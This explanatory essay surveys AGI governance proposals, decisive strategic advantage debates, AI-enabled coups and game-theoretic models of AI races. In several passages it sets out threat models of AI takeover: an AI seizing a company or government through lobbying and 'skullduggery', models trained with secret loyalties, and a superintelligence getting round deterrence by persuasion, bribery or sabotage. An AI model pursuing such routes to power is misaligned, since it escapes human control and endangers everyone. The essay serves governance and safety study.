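In 2023, AI companies ran experiments on parts of Karnofsky's question. Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company but can choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model to follow the result.

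This work was useful, but it addressed a much smaller question. The public can vote on how a chatbot should answer people without deciding who may build a superintelligence or who can stop them.

A dispute at OpenAI also showed how much bargaining matters. In November 2023 the company's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The board had formal control, including the right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff.

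### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

Nine years after the first version of the desiderata, Bostrom (2025) published a design in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. It starts from what powerful people might accept, unlike Dafoe's cluster, which started from what everyone would want. In a preamble, Bostrom described it as "basically the status quo", or more exactly a model that the status quo imperfectly resembles. He wasn't strongly convinced of it but wanted people to be able to compare it with other options.

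In Bostrom's proposal, one or more companies develop AGI, and almost anyone in the world can buy shares. In the fullest version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", trades on the stock market. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, may also invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Bostrom hopes charities with a mission to benefit humanity will also own a large block of shares. He takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. Competition usually helps consumers, but a single leader could pause to make its system safe without fear that a rival would overtake it.

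Every share earns part of the profits, but shares can carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, but classes B and C might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C serving as founder shares for key parties.

Votes could be much more concentrated than profits. Suppose 90 out of every 100 shares are class A, nine are class B and one is class C. The class C owners would get 1 per cent of the profits and about 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only an example and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. Even so, a handful of people could control a company that was open to investors all over the world.

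The host government could still regulate the company, block a dangerous product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. A project would go ahead only if both the company and the government wanted it, which Bostrom sees as a check on each.

Investors would need some reason to believe the government's promise. The company could put data centres and copies of its models abroad, so that no single government could seize everything. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys. Suppose nine countries each send the data centres a signed message at regular intervals, and the machines run only if at least four messages arrive. No country could stop the project alone, but any six could stop it by withholding their messages.

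Bostrom relies most on self-interest. If politicians and wealthy families in many countries own shares, they will have personal reasons to resist a seizure. He also thinks property law has a longer record than any institution people might invent for AGI.

One objection is that poor people can't afford shares. Bostrom replies that the alternative could be more unequal. If the United States nationalised AGI development, it would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts ownership of such a project at about 0.96, even if all Americans share equally, and world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the gains further, and governments or charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

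This is a fair argument against a purely American project, but the gap is small, and special voting shares could distribute power much more unequally than profits. The model also does badly on universal benefit, one of Bostrom's own desiderata. The girl in Azerbaijan would depend on her government, a charity or a generous shareholder. Bostrom points out that if one person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 per cent, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. He adds that this might not happen and may comfort few people beforehand.

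Another objection is that the model would enrich founders and early investors who, according to one of Bostrom's readers, had made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that these people had followed the existing rules, which creates a presumption against taking their property afterwards. A government could still add a higher tax rate for incomes above, say, a trillion dollars. That would address the complaint about money better than the one about control, because founders would keep their shareholder votes.

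Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, and doubts that anyone can yet design what comes next. Even in that period, events may move too fast for ordinary regulation. He suggests that senior officials meet regularly with the company, or that the government place representatives inside it.

### An Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, proposed putting governments in charge instead. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, uses the precedent of Intelsat, an international organisation that countries founded to build and own a global satellite telecommunications network. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a better guide than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly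 for commerce, not for war or science.

Intelsat's members were shareholders and expected a return. According to Bostrom, their votes depended on how much they had invested and how much they used the system. Exceptions included a separate chamber with one vote per country, regional quotas, and larger majorities for certain decisions. The United States dominated at first, but other members gained power over time.

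Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* gives MacAskill's best guess at how to design such a project and includes a draft treaty. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The monopoly would give members time to slow down and work on safety. In 2018, Dafoe had considered a similar body modelled on the Atomic Development Authority, a proposed agency that would have directly controlled dangerous nuclear materials.

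A small group of democracies would found and own the project. Each country would vote in proportion to its share, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project, guard the project against theft, and divide control of its computers and models among themselves.

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could win any decision that needed only a simple majority. Protection against an American dictatorship would therefore depend on requiring larger majorities for important decisions and on the other members' control of computers and models. That control matters more if an American government is willing to ignore the vote.

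One reason for the United States to share a technology in which it leads is that its partners would help pay for it. Forethought also argues that Intelsat proves governments can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat is good evidence that such an organisation can work, but weaker evidence that states would join one for AGI. Unlike a telephone network, which becomes more useful to its owner as other countries connect to it, a military lead becomes less useful when shared. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and built a rival, Intersputnik.

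Comparing the two models, Bostrom adds that a treaty would take longer to negotiate than a share issue, and that governments would have to find very large sums. The ban on outside training is meant to deal with rivals, but he doubts there is the political will for it. If there were, he argues, countries might also agree to let one open American company take the lead. He accepts that governments might see an official partnership as more legitimate, and that foreign members would prefer not to pay American tax on their share of the profits.

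When MacAskill posted the proposal as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), he wrote that he didn't currently plan to pursue the research further.

### Viatopia

A company or a treaty organisation might get humanity to superintelligence without settling what to do afterwards. When 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, asked MacAskill how people and trillions of AI beings might live together, he said he had "no clue what that good society looks like". MacAskill complained in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (January 2026) that almost nobody had proposed a positive vision of such a society, about seven years after Dafoe had asked for one.

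MacAskill proposes aiming for a good intermediate position. An essay for Forethought calls this *viatopia*, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He has suggested that in viatopia the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. He and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then debates what a good life is. Forethought now presents the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia.

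Viatopia has no owners or voting rules, and its safeguard is to keep options open. MacAskill prefers it to utopia because people have often been sure they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found the result appalling. Nearly everyone can agree to keep options open, but that agreement ends when someone has to decide who may close them. Waiting can also favour one side. If one government wants to ban the copying of digital minds and another wants to create billions of them, the second can act while the debate continues.

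One reader suggested leaving the future to markets, with taxes on harmful side effects and laws against monopoly. The reader considered this a version of viatopia because nobody would have to choose the final result. The proposal would still need a government that could enforce those laws against companies that own superintelligent AI. This again raises Dafoe's problem of how to make an authority strong enough to keep order without letting anyone capture it.

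## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and why did the idea leave and re-enter policy debate?

An authority that could restrain companies with superintelligent AI, and that nobody could overrule, would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It would also control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

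In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let it dominate the world, and use it to create a singleton. A project with that advantage might never use it. A singleton could also arise without one, for instance if countries agreed to a world government after a terrible war. Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

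### From a fast start to a permanent order

Bostrom's argument begins with the speed of progress. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises the relevant chapter for an online reading group. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Such a lead may not matter much in a slow field, but if AI progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts only slightly later could still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence.

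Suppose the leader in AI is six months ahead of its rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable, which is useful but hardly enough to dominate the world. If capability doubles every month, the same lead amounts to six doublings, and the leader's system is 64 times as capable. There is no agreed unit of capability, so these numbers only illustrate how the value of a lead depends on the pace of progress.

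A leader becomes dominant only if it uses its technology to stop others from catching up. People might hesitate to do that. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to take over the world. One member of the reading group suggested that the Americans would probably have declined to attack if the odds of global supremacy and destruction were even, whereas an AI that didn't mind risk might accept those odds. This difference in caution was one reason Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to turn its advantage into a singleton.

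The early atomic bomb may never have been a decisive advantage. Another member noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few cities would have defeated it. KatjaGrace added that the United States was already a large part of the world in 1945. A small group with the same weapon would have found domination much harder.

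The last step is from dominance to a lasting order. When a country adopts a ruinous system today, its competitors may overtake it, its people may leave, and foreign ideas may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would face none of these checks because there would be no other countries. Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind-control technology might also prevent revolts from within, which could let the order last forever, but that cryptography could make centralised control harder.

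Bostrom nonetheless thought that life from Earth would probably form a singleton eventually, partly because people have organised into ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. This trend took thousands of years and is weak evidence that one AI project will take over. He also argued that people who feared such a takeover might have reason to create a singleton by agreement first, since it could share the benefits more equally than one imposed by the winner of a race.

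### Could one project get that far ahead?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a reply to Bostrom's chapter that appeared alongside the summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners make more money by selling them than by keeping them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and even a 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

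A reader objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce everybody, since controlling a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, might be enough. Christiano himself described another exception. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up owning 90 per cent of what now mattered. He thought this could happen only if most people didn't see the change coming.

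Ben Garfinkel, who had asked for a taxonomy of AI scenarios in Flynn's post, became the best-known internal critic of the sudden version. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) accepted that AI might matter as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, but argued that this alone doesn't settle what to do about it. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he added that many older arguments seemed to assume a "brain in a box", a single system that reaches human-level ability before anything much like it exists. If progress is smoother, many groups will have nearly comparable systems at any given time, and people will meet weaker versions of each danger before the worst one.

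Smooth progress can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Near the end of that process, a project with a one-year lead could have superhuman systems while its closest rival had only just automated ordinary work.

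In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would become able to take over the world. He drew on military history, noting that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 and guessing that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was decisive in the industrial era, the equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times the speed and about four months at 100 times.

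The German example is weak because an army transported from 1939 to 1910 would also need fuel, spare parts and trading partners from 1939. Kokotajlo also overstated the value of a six-month lead by miscalculating it as 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. By his own 30-year standard, a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

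Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he said none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from around January 2021, he wrote that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

The size of a leader's advantage depends on how much of its progress comes from its own work. Suppose a project with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival, and capability then starts doubling every month instead of every year. If public discoveries speed up both projects, the leader remains 1.4 times as capable, but its lead shrinks to about two weeks. If each project speeds up because of its own AI, the rival starts to accelerate six months after the leader, by which time the leader is 64 times as capable. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the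 start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage.

When a reader asked whether the lead in ideas might be what counts after all, Kokotajlo said it might be. If a stock of secret inventions is enough to win a war, it makes little difference that the loser would have found them a month later. His retraction therefore weakens the case for dominance after gradual progress but doesn't refute it. He also found that Christiano, who had disagreed with him about companies, already agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

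### Spies, armies and submarines

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument also depended on the leader keeping its secrets. He didn't expect spies and leakers to become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

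An advanced AI system would probably be easier to steal than the bomb was. A country that stole nuclear designs still had to build reactors and obtain fissile material, whereas a member of KatjaGrace's group noted that an AI thief might need only a few thumb drives. The thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen system. Kokotajlo has since told Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI labs think Chinese intelligence has probably already penetrated the labs. This claim is second-hand, but if it's true, a lab can't count on secrecy to preserve its lead.

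A company would also have to deal with its own government. Christiano thought soldiers would be much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to seize everyone else's. Katja Grace observed that even extremely capable AI gives nobody control of the world if many owners each run their own copies.

Small groups have occasionally beaten enormous states. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, but disease, hostages and many local allies helped them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, so a takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advised one side.

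Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that a technological lead would let a country dominate the world. A country with far worse AI can still destroy its enemy's cities if a few of its nuclear-armed submarines survive. To dominate it, the leader would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons, or intercept nearly every missile. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, 2025) argues that AI is unlikely to make anyone confident of doing this, since the defender can adapt and a single failure would be catastrophic. A superintelligence might get around nuclear deterrence through persuasion, bribery or sabotage, without having to win a nuclear war.

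### Why it fitted public policy badly

By 2023 the idea was largely missing from proposals for governing frontier models, partly because Garfinkel had publicly questioned the sudden scenario and Kokotajlo had disowned his main argument for the gradual one. Kokotajlo had also become more interested in points of no return, after which people can no longer steer events, whether or not anyone can yet conquer the world. Maas noted in *Advanced AI Governance* that there was more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals, and work on decisive advantages was mostly about the problem.

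Some researchers also thought the language was dangerous. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if no country was racing, for instance by discouraging cooperation. An official who hears that the first country with superintelligence could rule the world may well decide that their own country should hurry.

The other explanations are inferences, because *Frontier AI Regulation* doesn't give them as reasons for concentrating on public safety. A regulator can require a safety test for every model trained above a certain amount of computation, but nobody knows how to measure when a lead has become decisive. The dangerous actor might also be the regulator's own government, which wouldn't subject itself to licensing. In November 2023 Britain invited China to its AI safety summit, where discussing world domination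 would have been awkward. People from leading AI companies had also helped to write the paper, and those companies could support its proposed rules about misuse and accidents without discussing whether they themselves might become too powerful.

### Aschenbrenner brings it back

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put dominance back at the centre of the debate with *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that automated researchers would produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition crushed Iraq with technology perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and might even let whoever held it destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent before the enemy could retaliate.

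This is close to the calculation that Kokotajlo made in 2019 and partly withdrew in 2021. It assumes that the leader will still be a year or more ahead once progress has accelerated. Aschenbrenner saw part of the problem and wrote at length about security, though better security does not stop rivals from making discoveries on their own. He believed that American labs protected their secrets so badly that they were in effect giving them to China, and he expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

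Aschenbrenner also wanted a large lead for safety, so that the United States could slow down at the most dangerous moment. Bostrom had made a similar point about a leader with time to spare. But China would see the same lead as preparation for conquest, and would have no good way to tell whether it was meant for that or for safety.

Officials could act on Aschenbrenner's version of the idea because he named a rival, gave a date and listed tasks, such as securing labs and building power stations. Earlier writers had mostly discussed an unnamed project in an unspecified decade. This probably explains some of his influence, although AI progress since ChatGPT had made his subject much easier to take seriously.

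### Deterring a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accepted much of Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes but rejected an American race to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they argued that no great power would let a rival pursue a monopoly on superintelligence unopposed. Other states would have good reason to sabotage the project, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and everyone might die if it lost control of its system.

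Hendrycks and colleagues called this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. A threatened state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. They thought states could make the threat more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. The rest of their strategy was to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthen national economies and armies.

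In 2018, Dafoe listed preventive war among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed threatening something close to preventive war as one way to keep the peace.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other can retaliate. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has the weapon, so it has an incentive to strike early. The threat works more like Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor than like the nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union.

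Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubted that states would know when to sabotage a rival's AI or could do enough damage if they tried. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but a rival's AI might improve gradually inside an ordinary data centre, and its owner could keep copies elsewhere. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a state that waits until AI is rapidly improving itself may act too late, so it would need a much earlier and clearer threshold.

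These objections are strong, but states don't need perfect information to fear sabotage. If Chinese agents are inside American labs, they make it harder for the United States to keep a lead and easier for China to tell whether a decisive lead is coming. But a state that hides its work better may frighten its rival into attacking sooner.

RAND also published a more cautious account of how AGI might affect national power. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" as one problem, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim couldn't retaliate. The other four were a broader shift in power, help for non-experts who want weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability as countries compete. They noted that a country's ability to adopt a technology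 had often mattered more in the past than inventing it first. On that view, a country could build the best AI and still fall behind one whose factories and army used AI better. They advised the US government to prepare for several possible futures rather than just one.

### Taking over one country first

A small group could also use AI to seize its own country, rather than to compete with other states or companies. Kokotajlo suggested this in his 2021 review. He imagined a company taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery" rather than by fighting it. Usually, AI would already have taken over the company.

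*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), develops the version of this idea in which people use AI to seize power. People who want to seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, and coups have failed when they refused. If AI systems can do the jobs of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs their consent.

Davidson and colleagues described three ways this could happen. First, a president might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys him instead of the law. Second, an AI company's executive, or a hostile intelligence agency, might train models with a secret loyalty, which the models could pass on to the systems they help build. Third, a few people at a leading lab might keep its most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade on a scale nobody else could match.

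A coup of this kind doesn't require defeating a nuclear power. Nuclear-armed submarines deter foreign governments, but they don't protect citizens from their own president or from whoever controls the software the president depends on. The plotters also need a smaller lead, because they have to outmatch only the other institutions in one country. If the coup happened in the country with the best AI, the new rulers would be well placed to seek dominance abroad.

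The remedies Davidson and colleagues propose are also much more like ordinary regulation. They want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, independent auditors to search models for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. They also want several bodies, including the executive, courts and legislatures, to have access to powerful AI. A country might be able to adopt these measures without deciding whether Bostrom was right about singletons.

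The proposals conflict with Aschenbrenner's plan. A secret national project would make theft harder, but it would also give a few people control of the most capable systems and leave fewer outsiders to check them. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. "Basically 10 minds" would then make almost every decision, and he said nobody could yet choose their values because the alignment problem is unsolved.

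Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project and has written, with many co-authors, *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence. As Lawfare describes it, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither would race out of fear of what the other might be doing. This openness would make it harder to build up a lead in secret and give each side earlier warning if the other tried. It would probably also help the country that was behind to catch up, so the leader would have to care more about avoiding a race than about winning one.

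## What did formal models of a race to AGI show?

A leader in AI can use part of its lead for safety, but its rivals limit how much. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for FHI, modelled this limit. Bova and colleagues later added a windfall clause to the model.

### The lead divided by enmity

Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus that level, and the highest score wins. Complete safety therefore lowers a team's score by one unit of capability, and a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that amount. As in the windfall version, the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster.

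A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of *s*. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

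*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is 80 per cent at an enmity of 1, 60 per cent at 0.5 and zero at 0.2. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the second team's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it gives up or barely overtakes. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could expect 0.3 from giving up and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake and the leader would lose.

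Armstrong and colleagues state this formula in a few lines. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches the same formula as a special case of a more general model. It also gives the second team's safety level, (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. In the middle case that is 0.2, which brings the second team's score level with the leader's. The leader still wins, but any more safety would put it behind the second team. At an enmity of 1, the second team takes no precautions.

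*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites Armstrong and colleagues, warns that whoever is willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. In their model, though, the most capable team always wins, and the danger is that it has to drop most of its precautions to do so.

### More teams and more information

The size of the lead varies from race to race, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, the teams are so alike that skipping precautions decides the race, and when μ is large, skill usually decides it. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

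| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader has to worry about the team in second place, and the gap between the top two is on average half as large with five teams as with two. The exception is at μ = 4 in the middle column, where teams know only their own capabilities. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

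The result on the number of teams has some later support. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. Teams that know nothing are safest, because they can't tell whether they are ahead or behind and so have little reason to think that cutting corners will decide the race. The researchers thought AI research was close to this state in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

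In the top two rows of the table, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves, so Armstrong and colleagues go too far when they say in their abstract that danger increases the more the teams know about each other. They acknowledge this later in the report, where they advise teams to share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep secrets otherwise. They also recommend building trust, merging projects and choosing technical approaches that offer little gain from taking risks.

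The advice to reduce enmity has held up well. In the models by Emery-Xu and colleagues and by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, enmity also either raises the risk or makes no difference. Dafoe cited *Racing to the Precipice* in 2018 when he argued that misaligned AI was much more likely in a race. His argument doesn't depend on the paper's results about secrecy, which are less robust.

### Adding luck

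In the original model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small the difference. Real research involves luck, so in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model a higher score improves a team's chances but does not guarantee a win. They call the strength of this effect *decisiveness*. If decisiveness is 2, a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 60 per cent of the time. If it is 20, the same team wins about 98 per cent of the time, which is close to the original model.

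The race is usually safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because skipping precautions reduces safety just as much but raises the chance of winning by less.

Decisiveness can also change whether secrecy or openness is safer. In one example with high enmity, openness is more dangerous than secrecy if decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. Two teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners only if a small advantage is likely to be decisive. As luck becomes more important, both quickly become more careful. A team that knows only that it is weak has less reason to change its behaviour, because it is probably far behind.

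So a government deciding whether to publish its AI capabilities would first have to know how predictable AI research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early on, when nobody knows what will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. If so, openness would be safest early in a race and might become dangerous near the end.

### Laggards and safer technology

In these models, each team makes one choice and then the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race with many rounds. Dafoe co-wrote this draft a year after GovAI left Oxford, and the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues came out four months after *Frontier AI Regulation*, so researchers were still modelling races while the field was turning to frontier models.

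In this model, two states learn about a technology at unpredictable times. In each round, a state can wait or deploy either a more powerful or a more cautious version of what it has. The more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough can master the technology and use it without risk, unless its rival wins or causes a disaster first.

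Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer can increase the risk. Suppose a state uses a weaker version with a 5 per cent risk of disaster because the powerful version has a 40 per cent risk. If researchers cut the powerful version's risk to 15 per cent, the state may switch to it, tripling the risk it takes. Its rival may then feel pressure to do the same. Once the powerful version is safe enough, further improvements reduce the overall risk. This happens sooner when enmity is high, since hostile states need less encouragement to use the powerful version.

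They also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. States that are nearly even probably won't cut corners on safety if that could cause a disaster, and a state that is far behind gives up. A state slightly behind can still win, but only by cutting corners. If it is hostile and fairly capable, it may take that risk, and the danger falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, it holds back, and a close race is more dangerous, as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

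In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) looked for a bargain between a leader and a laggard in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that such a pact can be self-enforcing, but if the rewards of being first are high, it works only when the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

### When would regulation help?

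*To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, examines when developers would behave unsafely without rules. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy successful strategies. Each developer either follows safety procedures, which costs money and slows it down, or ignores them. Unlike in the earlier FHI model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk.

A simplified version with two developers shows why a rule might help in some races but not others. Suppose a reckless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, a prize is worth proportionally more the sooner it comes, and neither developer cares about anything else.

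If both developers are reckless, each expects half the prize, 1.5 times as fast, but might lose it in a disaster. They do worse than two careful developers if the risk of disaster is above one in three. If only one is reckless, it can win the whole prize 1.5 times as fast, so it gains from being reckless unless the risk is above two in three. When the risk is between one in three and two in three, a rule that makes both careful leaves both better off, but neither would follow it without enforcement. When the risk is below one in three, a rule would only slow them down. When it is above two in three, neither gains from being reckless against a careful rival, although both may still be reckless if each expects the other to be.

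The case for regulation is stronger if a disaster also hurts people who aren't competing, since developers don't take the harm to those people into account. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) examines how the structure of a population of developers affects the race. In its model, developers compete for a final prize but also earn money from intermediate products in each round. Faster developers earn more, so they have a reason to skip precautions even if the final prize is far away.

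### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who want the United States to race often seem to assume a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race.

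They start from the assumptions of those who favour racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that, on these assumptions, a state that races risks a preventive attack by its rival, the loss of control of a system able to defeat great powers, and a coup by the few people in charge of the system.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

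The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, a state would hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would too, and if it were 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it would race. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China wouldn't build superintelligence.

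Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that racing carries more risks and fewer benefits than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race. They caution that only the order of the payoffs in their tables matters, not the specific numbers.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. If a disaster would harm everyone equally, whoever causes it, that harm cancels out when a state compares its options. This leaves only the fear of coming second, so both sides race.

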